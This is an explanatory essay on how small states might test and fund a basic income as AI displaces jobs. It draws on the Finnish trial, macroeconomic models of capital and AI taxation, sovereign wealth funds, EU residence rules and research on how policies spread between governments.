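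The higher tax would also affect many more people than the better incentive would. A worker earning about €3,700 a month would receive €560 and pay about €560 more in tax, so their income wouldn't change. But someone who now keeps 55 cents of each extra euro would keep only 40, which makes overtime or a promotion less attractive. The largest first-year gain that fits the Finnish data is 5.4 days of work per person, or just under a million days across the target group of 175,000 unemployed people. Finns with jobs work more than 500 million days a year, so a drop of 0.2 per cent would cancel that gain.

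A government could cover the cost by taxing consumption, property or company profits, although a small country that raises taxes on capital risks driving it abroad. The government could also reduce the payments. The trial tested none of these options, so the minister cannot use its results to choose between them.

### Two models of a permanent American scheme

Daruich and Fernández applied the same reasoning over several generations. In their main simulation, every American adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, roughly equivalent to the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign. This initially costs 18 per cent of GDP. To fund it, the government raises the average marginal tax rate on labour income by 28.6 percentage points immediately, and by another 6.1 points over time as the economy shrinks.

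People respond by working and saving less. In the long run, hours fall by about 17 per cent for workers who went to college and 23 per cent for those who did not, the capital stock falls by 27 per cent, and GDP falls by 19.9 per cent. Parents invest less in their children's skills, partly because higher taxes reduce the reward for a good education. The scheme cuts one standard measure of inequality in after-tax incomes by about half. Overall, though, adults alive at the start are as badly off as if they had lost 6 per cent of their consumption, and later generations as if they had lost 22 per cent.

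In a simulation where only one generation receives the payment and wages and interest rates are held fixed, the losses are much smaller than when everyone receives it. A trial, even one that lasted a lifetime, would resemble the one-generation case. Changes in wages and interest rates don't explain the difference, since they reduce the losses in the full simulation.

Other economists have reached more favourable conclusions with similar models. Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, found that replacing America's existing income support with a basic income of the same total cost would raise output and employment. A payment of $1,000 a month would lower both and require a much higher consumption tax. Daruich and Fernández note that an earlier version of the study nonetheless found long-run welfare gains from a large scheme. They say their results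 differ because Luduvice funds the payment by taxing consumption instead of labour and because the parents in his model do not invest in their children.

When Daruich and Fernández switch to a consumption tax, the average person in every generation gains too, but they show that the gain comes from relying less on labor taxes and that adding the basic income makes it smaller. Both models are therefore evidence against a payment large enough to live on if the aim is to keep output up. A modest payment that replaces other benefits looks much better.

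The part of the American result that comes from lower saving may not apply to a small country. If Finns saved less, foreign investors could pay for much of the machinery those savings would have funded, and would receive the profits. When Daruich and Fernández hold the capital stock and the interest rate constant, the adults alive at the start gain from the scheme and the long-run loss shrinks. A permanent basic income could therefore have tolerable results in a small state that the United States could not reproduce, because no outside pool of savings is large enough to replace lost American saving as easily.

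The economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein argued in a 2019 review that trials would do little to settle the main questions about basic income. In a passage that Daruich and Fernández quote, Hoynes and Rothstein write that there is already good evidence on how money affects people's work in the short run and on how extra family income helps children. They see the open questions as being about long-run effects, which are much harder to study with experiments.

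The later trial in Illinois and Texas supports their first point, because it found the modest fall in work that earlier research suggested. Their argument is weaker where a policy's short-run effects are in doubt, as they were with the Finnish incentive.

### Trials in an economy that still has jobs

The rich-country trials took place where most people could find a job, but they are meant to inform policy for an economy where AI has eliminated many jobs. That difference would change both the policy's effect on work and its cost.

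When jobs are scarce, stronger incentives to work may change who gets hired without changing how many people work. If 2,000 trial recipients look harder for work and take jobs that others would have had, the researchers will record an employment gain that would disappear if everyone had the same incentive. Research on work incentives, which has taken up much of the effort in these trials, would therefore matter less to a government facing mass displacement.

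If AI eliminated a quarter of Finnish jobs, along with a quarter of total wages, the gross cost of a basic income would still be €31 billion, but it would rise from 27 to 36 per cent of wages. The state would have to support the 650,000 newly jobless people anyway, so the extra cost of paying everyone, compared with paying only pensioners and people without work, would fall from €17.5 billion to about €13 billion. Displacement therefore weakens the objection that a universal payment costs far more than unemployment benefit. But it also leaves less wage income to tax to fund either one, so the government would need to tax the profits from AI or find some other source of money.

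Daruich and Fernández tried to allow for automation by making wages more volatile and periods without work more frequent. The losses from a basic income shrank but remained sizeable. This is useful evidence about an economy with less secure jobs, but weaker evidence about one where AI produces much of the output, because their model still relies on people's work and savings to produce everything. If AI could replace the lost hours, people working less need not cause a 20 per cent fall in GDP.

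Defenders of trials reply that employment isn't the only outcome worth measuring, and that trials also record how people feel, how they spend their time, and whether the administration works. The Finnish evidence on well-being is closer to the AI case than it looks, because the recipients were already out of work. Their purchases of psychiatric medicines fell, but most of their friends had jobs. Being out of work might be less shameful if it were common, or more frightening if nobody expected the jobs to come back. The same doubt applies to the leisure results from Illinois and Texas, where recipients had more free time for three years but knew they could probably find work afterwards.

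The administrative lessons depend much less on the state of the labour market. The Marshall Islands had to stop paying people who had moved abroad, and Kela had to decide how to treat parents whose old benefit included money for children. Any government would face such problems, with or without AI. Finland's tax authority could not adapt its rates in time for an experiment with 2,000 people. A government that had to pay 4.6 million people during a jobs crisis would need to have solved that problem beforehand.

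## Taxing AI income in a small open economy

If AI displacement shrank the wages that governments can tax, they would have to rely more on taxing the owners of machines and software. A small country can't easily test that kind of funding. Finland and Denmark, for example, are small open economies, meaning they are open to trade and investment but too small to affect world prices or the return that investors can earn worldwide. When one of them raises its tax on capital, investors can avoid the tax by investing elsewhere.

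### Who pays a tax on capital

Economists usually start with a simple model in which output per worker is

$$y = A k^{a}.$$

Here $k$ is capital per worker, meaning machines, buildings and computers, $A$ measures how productive the country is, and $a$ is the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of capital. One more unit of capital earns $aAk^{a-1}$ before tax. Investors can earn a return of $r$ abroad, so they invest at home only up to the point where their earnings after a tax $t$ match it:

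$$(1-t)\,aAk^{a-1} = r.$$

With a higher tax, capital has to earn more before tax, which happens only if there is less of it. Solving for $k$ shows that capital per worker shrinks to $(1-t)^{1/(1-a)}$ of its old level, and wages shrink to $(1-t)^{a/(1-a)}$ of theirs.

The table shows the effect of a 20 per cent tax. A capital share of 0.35 is close to the usual figure for rich countries, and the higher shares represent economies where AI does more of the work. The last two columns give revenue as a percentage of output before the tax.

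| Capital share | Fall in capital per worker | Fall in wages | Revenue if no capital left | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 29% | 11% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.60 | 43% | 28% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 59% | 16.0% | 6.6% |

Investors lose nothing in this model, since they still earn $r$. Workers lose more than the government gains. In the first row, wages fall from €65 to about €57.60 for every €100 of original output, and the tax brings in €6.20. If the government gave all of that revenue to workers, they would still be more than a euro worse off. A tax on wages would have raised the same money with a smaller loss to workers.

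AI makes this worse by raising the capital share. At a capital share of 0.6, the government loses more than a quarter of the revenue it expected. At 0.8 it loses more than half, so the tax raises less than at 0.6 even though there is more capital income to tax.

The formula probably exaggerates how much capital would leave, because it assumes that firms can swap machines for workers fairly easily. If that is harder, as many estimates suggest, capital in the first row might fall by about 19 per cent instead of 29. Wages would still fall by about 12 per cent, because investors would require the same return and the tax would have to come out of workers' pay.

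A large economy suffers less because it affects the world return. When capital leaves the United States, the extra investment elsewhere lowers what investors can earn there. In the same model, if a country held a quarter of the world's capital, which is roughly the American share of world output, its capital per worker would fall by about 24 per cent and its wages by 9 per cent. Size alone therefore helps only a little. Large economies benefit more from funding much of their investment with domestic savings and from companies wanting to be near big markets. If all countries raised the tax together, capital could not escape it by moving abroad, and wages would fall only if people saved less.

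A short trial would mislead in the other direction. Owners can't move a factory overnight, so they respond by not replacing machines as they wear out. If ordinary equipment loses 5 per cent of its value a year, the stock would take nearly seven years to fall by 29 per cent. After two years the stock would be down by about a tenth, revenue would be close to the forecast, and the finance ministry could call the tax a success. AI hardware wears out much faster. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that it loses 18 per cent of its value a year, so the same fall would take less than two years.

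### Profits of foreign AI companies

The model covers capital that earns a normal return. A company that earns AI rents, the profits above that return, can pay some tax and still prefer to stay. But these rents are hard for a small state to tax because the companies are mostly American- or Chinese-owned and book their profits elsewhere.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built his simulation to find out which taxes could capture such profits. It has 2,000 households, a government and a foreign owner of the AI, and it runs for 600 periods. Competition pushes the return on robots down to the normal level, but the AI model earns a markup, which local businesses pay to its foreign owner as a licence fee. Wossnig set that markup at a quarter of the value added in office-type work, or about 13 per cent of national output. He had Britain in mind, but a small state that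 imports its AI is in the same position.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No new taxes | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Ordinary corporation tax raises almost nothing, because a local business deducts the licence fee as a cost and is left with only a normal profit. The levy works better because it applies to sales, which take place where the customers are. It brought in 3.7 per cent of output wherever the company put its servers, so a country would not need to host data centres to collect it. The last column reflects the simulation's assumption that the foreign owner spends its profits on local shares. Without a tax, it ends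 up owning more than two-thirds of the country's capital.

For Finland, 3.7 per cent of output would be roughly €10 billion a year, or about 60 per cent of the net cost of the cheaper version of a €560 payment. But that revenue would come from a future economy in which AI does most office work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on AI spending. If Finns spent 2 per cent of GDP on AI services today, a levy at that rate would raise about €170 million.

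Several of Wossnig's assumptions favour the taxes. In his simulation, new investment does not go abroad to escape a tax. Robots already at work can't leave, but an owner can put the next one in Estonia, so the 1.5 per cent is probably too high for a small open economy. Tax treaties also usually cap withholding on licence fees well below 30 per cent. The markup is a guess about the future, since the leading AI companies still lose money and OpenAI does not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. Wossnig argues that the guess is cautious and that the markup could reach a quarter of output or more if a few companies gain more power over prices.

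He also tested what happens if AI companies react to the levy by offering less. Long-run output fell to about 78 per cent of the untaxed level, and revenue was 5 to 25 per cent lower than without this reaction. Revenue still rose with every increase in the rate up to 40 per cent. However, he capped the yearly damage in these runs, so they don't show whether revenue would keep rising if companies reacted more strongly.

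Companies can also pass the levy on to their customers. When Britain introduced a 2 per cent digital services tax in 2020, Amazon and Google raised their charges to British sellers and advertisers by 2 per cent. The American government also objects to such taxes and has considerable leverage over countries that depend on exporting to the United States. Canada, with about 40 million people, abandoned its digital tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a country of five million would be in a weaker position.

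*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) predicts that in an economy where AI can do every job, nearly all income would go to the owners of chips and robots, because these would be scarce while software costs almost nothing to copy. Wossnig instead expects the profits to come from AI models, because few companies can build a leading model, while anyone can buy chips, so competition will push down the profits from chips. Current profits fit the paper's prediction better. The chip designer Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, while OpenAI and other leading developers of AI models still lose money. That could change once chips are easier to get.

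If Wossnig is right, small states can tax AI profits where the customers are. If Growiec and colleagues are right, the income comes from physical capital that its owners can put in any country, so the losses in the first table apply and the capital share keeps rising.

The dispute also bears on the popular idea of a token tax, a charge on each small unit of text that an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues rank it last among the policies they survey because they expect software's share of income to shrink towards zero. Wossnig quotes a more practical objection from the commentator Dave Friedman, who points out that the price per token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge that is small today would soon exceed the price.

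### Land, consumption and residents' investments

Owners cannot move land abroad, and its quantity hardly changes, so taxing it does little harm. Electricity is also attractive to tax, since data centres need a lot of it and governments already meter it. A small country with cheap power can tax the electricity data centres use, but only up to the amount they save by being there. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and they keep drilling because the oil is under Norwegian waters.

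Most countries don't have enough income from land and other natural resources to fund a payment like Finland's €560. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has changed little over time. Even the cheaper version of the Finnish payment would cost about 6 per cent of GDP. Taxing land would also require assessors to separate the value of a plot from that of the buildings on it.

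A consumption tax is the easiest tax for a small state to collect. It applies to imported goods and services as well as local ones, and it does not discourage anyone from building a factory. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose research Growiec and colleagues report, think a consumption tax should be the main source of revenue while AI is still taking over tasks. They argue that governments would later have to tax capital directly, because AI systems might use up much of what the economy produces without any person consuming it.

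But a tax on consumption takes money from residents, not from the foreign owners of AI. Household spending in Finland equals roughly half of GDP. Raising the €17.5 billion would take about an eighth of that spending, on top of a standard VAT rate of 25.5 per cent, and the higher prices would reduce what the €560 could buy. The tax would also take a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn, although many of them would gain overall because everyone would receive the same payment.

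A government can also tax its residents on what they earn from shares anywhere in the world. A Dane who owns American technology shares would pay Danish tax on the dividends, and no factory would leave Denmark as a result. More than 100 countries now exchange information about bank accounts, which makes foreign investments harder to hide.

A wealth tax would lead some rich residents to leave, though perhaps fewer than politicians fear. Wossnig relies on research that found about 2 per cent fewer very wealthy residents for each percentage point of wealth tax. People also find ways to report less wealth. The larger problem is that residents of a small country own only a small part of the AI industry. Wossnig finds that if a foreign company earns the profits, a tax on residents' wealth does not reach those profits.

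In the United States, by contrast, residents own much of the AI industry. The country could therefore use ordinary taxes on dividends, capital gains and wealth, and a small state's experience with a sales levy would be of limited use to it. Germany and Britain import most of their AI, so they have more to learn from that experience.

### What the reviews of policy recommend

Growiec and colleagues conclude that two approaches are most likely to reduce inequality permanently once AI can do every job. In the first, which they call universal basic capital, everyone owns a share of the capital that they can't sell. In the second, the government taxes capital to fund a basic income that rises as capital income grows. They add that both would work better with international coordination. One proposal they discuss would reduce the need for coordination by basing each company's contribution on its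 sales in the country instead of on where it invests.

Their conclusions come from a theoretical framework that does not estimate the size of the effects, and they are about inequality, not total income. In that framework, a country whose AI profits go abroad looks more equal because the richest owners live elsewhere, even though its people are poorer as a group. A small state would care about that lost income at least as much as about inequality.

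Growiec and colleagues also write that no country has permanently introduced a universal basic income. The Marshall Islands scheme may be an exception, since it has no means test and no end date. They could reply that it excludes foreign residents, that it depends on an annual plan and budget, or that about $800 a year is too little to count. Either way, a trust fund pays for the scheme, so it doesn't show how to fund a basic income from taxes.

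*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven economic policies by how they would affect people's welfare and say in decisions, whether they would last under different scenarios, and how feasible they are. It finds some more feasible than others. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, and they wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched in September 2026. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

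Another Google DeepMind paper titled *Economic Policy for AGI* covers 24 measures and favours starting with a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person earns more. Suppose someone without earnings received €560 a month and lost 15 cents of it for every euro of wages. The payment would end at a monthly wage of about €3,700. Up to that wage, the result is the same as paying everyone €560 and adding 15 points to the tax on wages. The government's budget looks much smaller than if it paid everyone, which may help a finance minister, but people with higher wages still have to fund the payments.

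AI companies are also unsure how to fund these payments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that unprecedented unemployment would require new sources of tax revenue, and mentions public wealth funds and shared ownership as ways to spread the money. The company is "less certain about the right answers" for that scenario than for milder ones. Its support for the principle is useful because it would probably have to pay some of these taxes, but the tax rate matters more.

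### Owning AI companies through a public fund

A small country that can't tax a foreign company's profits can buy part of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, where the state has saved its oil revenue since 1996, shows how this would work. The fund invests entirely abroad. At the end of 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, and it owned about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. It receives its part of AI profits whichever country the companies book them in, and it doesn't cause investors to leave Norway.

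Norway's government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year, the return it expects after inflation. That would come to more than $10,000 per person, but the government puts the money into the ordinary budget instead of paying a dividend. It covers roughly a quarter of spending.

A country without oil would have to save the money first. At a 3 per cent withdrawal rate, Finland would need a fund of about €580 billion, twice its GDP, to cover €17.5 billion a year. If it saved 1 per cent of GDP annually and earned 5 per cent after inflation, building the fund would take about 50 years. Most forecasts place severe AI displacement much sooner than that.

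The fund also might not make unusual profits from AI. Share prices already include what investors expect companies to earn, so a buyer today makes unusual profits only if AI does better than the market expects. The shares would still be a kind of insurance, because they would probably rise most if workers lose most. Korinek and Lockwood make a similar argument for spreading ownership of AI companies. However, the fund couldn't yet buy everything it wanted. In October 2026, the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) described the public offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic as still to come.

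Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a quicker route for the United States, in which the federal government would take half of the major AI companies, a stake he values at $7 trillion. Cameron objects that AI firms are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One difference is that Norway saved money from oil the state already owned, while Sanders would take shares from private investors. A small state can't demand shares in an American company, so it has to buy them at the market price.

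Large economies would also find it hard to copy a fund that worked well in Norway. Norway can pay for part of its spending with other countries' profits because it is small. If every large economy tried to do the same, they would bid up the price of the same shares, and the world as a whole has no foreign profits to draw on.

### The global minimum tax

International cooperation could reduce the pressure on small states. The global minimum tax, which about 140 countries agreed on in 2021, aims to make multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent tax in each country where they operate. If a company pays less in one country, that country can collect the difference, and if it doesn't, the company's home country or another country where it operates can.

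The model shows why this could help. If investors faced a 15 per cent tax everywhere, a country that charged 20 per cent would lose investment only because of the extra five points. With a capital share of 0.35, capital per worker would fall by 9 per cent instead of 29, and wages by 3 per cent instead of 11.

The real agreement offers less protection. It exempts some profit in proportion to a company's staff and equipment, so countries can still compete for data centres. It also does not cover smaller companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement for companies based in the United States, which has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Other governments can no longer collect the difference when an American company pays less than the minimum in a third country, but they can still apply their own minimum tax to profits the company books in their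 countries.

The arrangement therefore does little for a small state that buys AI services from abroad. If an American company sells to Danes and books the profit in a low-tax country, Denmark gets nothing from the minimum tax. The sales levy that Wossnig recommends would let Denmark tax those sales, but it is the tax the US government resists most.

Small countries where the profits are booked do better. Wossnig notes that European customers of OpenAI sign contracts with either its Irish company or its American parent. Excluding a one-off payment from Apple, Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, mostly from foreign multinationals. That is around €5,000 per resident, close to the yearly cost of the Finnish payment. Ireland has started putting some of the money into a long-term public fund.

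In theory, Ireland could fund a modest basic income by taxing profits that companies make all over Europe. Germany couldn't copy this, because foreign customers wouldn't generate enough profit to fund one for 83 million people. Other governments could change the tax rules or persuade the companies to leave, so a permanent payment would depend on a few firms' decisions.

### Migration and residence rules

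A generous payment may attract people from other countries, which matters more for a smaller country. The European Union has about 450 million people. If one in a thousand moved to Finland for the payment, the number of adults there would rise by about a tenth, and paying each of them €6,720 a year would cost about €3 billion a year. The same number of newcomers would increase Germany's adult population by well under 1 per cent. Some newcomers would work and pay tax, which would offset part of the cost.

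Denmark provides some of the best evidence on whether benefits attract immigrants. In 2002 the government roughly halved benefits for new immigrants from outside the EU, and it later repealed the cut and then reinstated it. In *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020) found that the first cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, a sizeable number for a small country, and that the repeal almost exactly reversed the effect. They stress that many other things influence migration, and that benefits mainly affect where people go once they have decided to move.

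A basic income might attract fewer people than those benefits, because rich countries already support people without work and €560 a month is not much to live on in Helsinki. But severe AI displacement would make it more attractive. If neighbouring countries had millions of unemployed people and no similar payment, a small state that tested its scheme in normal times would have underestimated how many people would come.

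Governments can limit this with residence rules. Alaska requires a full calendar year of residence, and the Marshall Islands pays only citizens. Such rules often face legal limits. Alaska first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down in *Zobel v. Williams* in 1982 because it treated newer residents as worth less than long-term ones, and the state switched to equal payments.

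EU members have less freedom than Alaska to refuse the payment to newcomers. Finland could probably refuse it to people from other EU countries who have neither a job nor enough money to support themselves, at least for their first five years. It would have much more difficulty refusing someone who takes a job there, because EU law gives such workers the same social benefits as citizens. Newcomers who can't support themselves would therefore, in effect, have to work to receive a payment that is meant to have no work requirement.

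Residence rules do not stop the people who pay for the scheme from leaving. Denmark gives highly paid foreigners a lower tax rate for their first years in the country, and Kleven and other economists found in 2014 that this had roughly doubled the number of foreigners earning enough to qualify. If a lower rate brings high earners in, a much higher one, such as a rate raised by the 15 points in the Finnish calculation, would probably keep some of them away.

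## How policies spread from one government to another

A small state could solve its funding problems, run a basic income for years and publish excellent data, and larger countries might still ignore it. Since at least the 1960s, political scientists have studied how one government's choices influence another's, a process they call policy diffusion. Their main difficulty is that governments also adopt the same policy independently. If AI put many Danes and Germans out of work at the same time, both countries might start paying their residents. Even if Denmark started a year earlier, its scheme might not have influenced Germany's decision.

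### One policy, four mechanisms

Suppose Denmark starts paying every adult €560 a month and funds part of the cost with a levy on AI companies' sales to Danish customers. Neighboring Germany has about fourteen times as many people. The Danish scheme could influence German policy through learning, competition, imitation or coercion.

Learning happens when officials change their beliefs about a policy because of what it did elsewhere. If German officials saw that Danes kept working and rents barely rose, they might decide that a payment was less risky than they had thought. If they saw Danish employment fall, they might drop the idea, which would be just as useful. The case for small-state experiments rests mainly on learning, because it is the only mechanism in which the results matter.

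Competition occurs when a government responds to the effect of another country's policy on its own economy. The Danish levy might lead companies that use a lot of AI to expand in Hamburg instead of Copenhagen, and Germany would then gain by having no levy. But if the Danish payment drew German nurses across the border, Germany would have a reason to offer something similar. The German government could respond in either case without knowing whether the payment helped Danes.

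Imitation means copying another government to resemble it, without much thought for the consequences. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, compare it to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. By contrast, a child who avoids a hot stove after watching someone get burned is learning. A German party that admired the Nordic welfare states would be imitating if it promised a Danish-style payment before anyone had evaluated the original.

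Coercion is pressure from a stronger government or an international body. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) describes how powerful countries and international lenders push particular policies by threatening sanctions or promising aid. Denmark has no such power over Germany, but Washington could threaten Denmark with tariffs over the levy, as it did with Canada. Coercion is therefore more likely to end a small state's experiment than to spread it, unless a large power adopts the policy first and presses others to follow.

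If Germany introduced a payment two years after Denmark, any of these mechanisms could explain it. Researchers need many adoptions to tell the mechanisms apart. They look at which governments follow which, how quickly and over what distance.

### Smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden studied local smoking rules from 1975 to 2000 in every American city that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000. They tracked when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. A city without a given rule had, on average, a 1.5 per cent chance of adopting it in any one year.

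They used a separate measure for each mechanism. For learning, they used the share of the state's population living in places that already had the rule, because officials can learn more from a policy that more people have tried. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule by the city's own population, because a small town surrounded by places where diners can smoke has more restaurant trade to lose. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the state had adopted the rule. For coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law and whether that law pre-empted (barred or limited) local rules.

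They tested each mechanism alone and then all four together. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered a city's odds of adopting a rule in a given year. The last column is calculated from the coefficients in their combined model.

| Change | Effect on odds, tested alone | Effect on odds, tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: rule reaches another 10% of the state's population | +49% | +38% |
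| Competition: nearby population without the rule grows by about nine times the city's own | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation: nearest bigger city has the rule | about three times as high | +58% |
| Coercion: state has its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion: state law pre-empts local rules | −94% | −94% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the chance is as low as 1.5 per cent a year, the odds are nearly equal to it, so a 49 per cent rise in the odds raises the chance to about 2.2 per cent a year.

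The effect of a bigger neighbour shrinks most when the mechanisms are tested together. A city whose nearest bigger neighbour has a smoking rule usually has other cities in its state with the rule too, and officials can learn from all of them, so much of what looked like imitation was probably learning. Shipan and Volden checked this by predicting adoption from conditions two years earlier. The coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. That fits the theory, because a council that wants to look like its neighbour has no reason to wait, whereas a policy's results take years to accumulate.

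Shipan and Volden measured only the opportunity to learn, because nobody recorded whether council members had read any studies. They defend this indirect measure by pointing out that cities rarely repealed smoking rules and that public health research had found such rules effective. For a policy whose success is disputed, such as basic income, a rising number of adopters would be much weaker evidence of learning.

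The coercion result shows how easily a higher level of government can stop local experiments. The tobacco industry lobbied states to pre-empt local rules because it was losing to city councils. When North Carolina passed a pre-emptive law, it gave local governments three months to adopt their own rules first. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### What the size of a government changes

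Shipan and Volden found that the smaller a city was, the more it followed its larger neighbour. The neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 per cent in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. They only looked for imitation of larger cities, because earlier research had found that leading cities tend to be larger and richer, so we cannot tell from their data whether large cities also copy small ones.

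Larger cities were better at learning. Each additional 1 per cent of the state's population living under a rule raised the odds of adoption by 3.2 per cent in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 per cent in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute this to bigger and more professional administrations. Larger cities also worried less about losing customers. A city of 50,000 had about 4 per cent lower odds of adopting a rule if a neighbouring city of the same size lacked one, but the effect vanished at around 147,000 people.

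If countries behave similarly, a small state can't rely on prestige to get a large one to copy its policies, but the large one will be relatively well equipped to use the small state's good results. Denmark and Finland may be partial exceptions, since people elsewhere admire their public services more than their size would suggest.

A small adopter also adds little to the population living under a policy. Finland has about 1.2 per cent of the European Union's population and Germany about 18 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the pattern among cities holds among EU governments. If it did, a Finnish basic income would raise other members' odds of adopting one by about 4 per cent, and a German one by about 80 per cent.

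That gap may exaggerate the disadvantage of being small, because it depends on Shipan and Volden's decision to weight cities by population. They got largely similar results when they counted cities instead, so their data don't establish that officials learn less from a small adopter than from a large one. A randomised trial in Finland might also teach German officials more than a national scheme in France that nobody evaluated, and neither weighting adopters by population nor counting them would capture that difference.

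### From neighbours to party allies

Large cities led on smoking rules, but small governments can also go first. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies on subjects such as education, abortion, crime, guns and taxes through the 48 contiguous American states from the 1950s to 2020. They counted a state as an innovator on a policy if it adopted the policy in the first year any state did.

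DellaVigna and Kim found that neither population nor income predicted which states adopted policies first, although more urban states innovated more. This is evidence against the theory that states with more money and staff innovate more because they can more easily bear the fixed cost of designing a policy. California was the most frequent innovator, but Connecticut, with fewer than four million people, ranked among the leaders, and Texas and Florida were in the middle. Since 1990, states that vote more Republican have been more likely to introduce laws that other Republican-leaning states later adopt, and the same is true of Democratic-leaning states.

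DellaVigna and Kim then asked which states follow earlier adopters. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether the earlier adopters were concentrated among the states most like it. For example, if 16 states have adopted a law, chance alone would put about five of them among a given state's 15 nearest, and the measure of nearness would be close to zero. If ten of the 15 nearest had adopted it, the measure would be close to one. They built similar measures for states with similar presidential voting and for states where the same party controlled the government.

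In the 1970s, moving from zero to one on the measure of nearness raised a state's odds of adopting a policy in a given year by about 43 per cent, and the same move on the measure of similar voting raised them by about 11 per cent. By the 2010s, the increases were about 52 per cent for nearness and about 62 per cent for similar voting. Party control was the strongest predictor. When one party held a state's governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by other states under the same party raised that state's odds by about 90 per cent.

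Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, illustrates the change. When the federal government first offered to share the cost in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four. Their political leaning did not predict the order in which they joined. In the 2010s the federal government offered to pay the whole cost of covering more people until 2016, and 90 per cent afterwards. States that voted Republican held back, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

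One possible explanation is that voters in these states have come to want different things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by adding survey data on voters' policy views, along with migration between states as a stand-in for the flow of information. The effect of similar voting fell by nearly a third, but the effect of party control hardly changed. When one party took full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned its way rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies that leaned the other way. There was no such effect from 1950 to 1989.

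The timing of these changes of control makes this better causal evidence than the rest of the research, which mostly describes patterns. When policies spread between nearby governments, for example, the cause could be learning, competition or shared problems. DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 policies, but among those that economists had evaluated, they found that party control now matters for the spread of both effective and ineffective ones.

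Policies also spread faster than they used to, but the increase came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years. The share that reached more than 20 did not rise. This pattern is consistent with many laws now spreading quickly among one party's states and then stopping.

Basic income divides politicians by party in most rich countries, so a successful scheme in a small state would probably influence governments with similar politics first. Better data might make little difference to a finance minister whose party opposes the idea. In Germany, Merz was already softening his party's line in public, but he was responding to AI's effect on jobs, not to a foreign scheme.

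### What voters hear and what governments look for

Voters can give politicians a reason to copy a foreign policy. In experiments reported in *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011), Americans shifted their positions substantially after learning that the United Nations recommended a family policy or that other countries had adopted it. Most of what voters usually hear about foreign policies, however, concerns large and nearby countries. Linos found that rich-country governments were disproportionately likely to copy the family policies of countries whose news their citizens follow.

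A small state is at a disadvantage in spreading its policies unless it has a large neighbour that pays attention to it. Swedes follow events in Finland, but few Americans do. Finland's basic income trial still became famous around the world because it was unusual, but later trials might attract less coverage. International organisations could partly make up for this lack of attention. Linos found that they had the most influence in countries whose citizens take an interest in the outside world, so a UN endorsement might help more in the Netherlands than in the United States.

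Politicians also choose which results to pay attention to. Gilardi, in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich democracies. His subject is closer to basic income than smoking rules are, and his evidence comes from sovereign countries. He starts from the idea that people update a belief in proportion to how uncertain they were. In a standard version of that model, the new belief is

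$$b_1 = (1-w)\,b_0 + w\,s,$$

where $b_0$ is what the official believed before, $s$ is the result from abroad, and $w$ is the weight the official puts on that result, between zero and one. The weight is higher when the official was unsure to begin with and when the result is precise.

Suppose a minister expects a basic income to cut employment by 10 per cent, and the Danish data show a fall of 1 per cent. If the minister gives the data a weight of one third, the new estimate is a fall of 7 per cent. A colleague who read the same report but was much more certain of the original estimate might just as reasonably give the data a weight of one tenth, and still expect a fall of about 9 per cent.

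Gilardi paired each country with every other country and looked at whether one cut its unemployment benefits after the other had done so, and how this depended on the results in the country that went first. When unemployment had fallen there, a cabinet made up entirely of left-wing ministers was about 7 percentage points more likely to follow. Right-wing governments did not respond to unemployment, probably because they already believed that cuts would reduce it. They responded to election results instead, and an all-right-wing cabinet was about 4 points more likely to follow when the governing party abroad had done well in elections after a cut.

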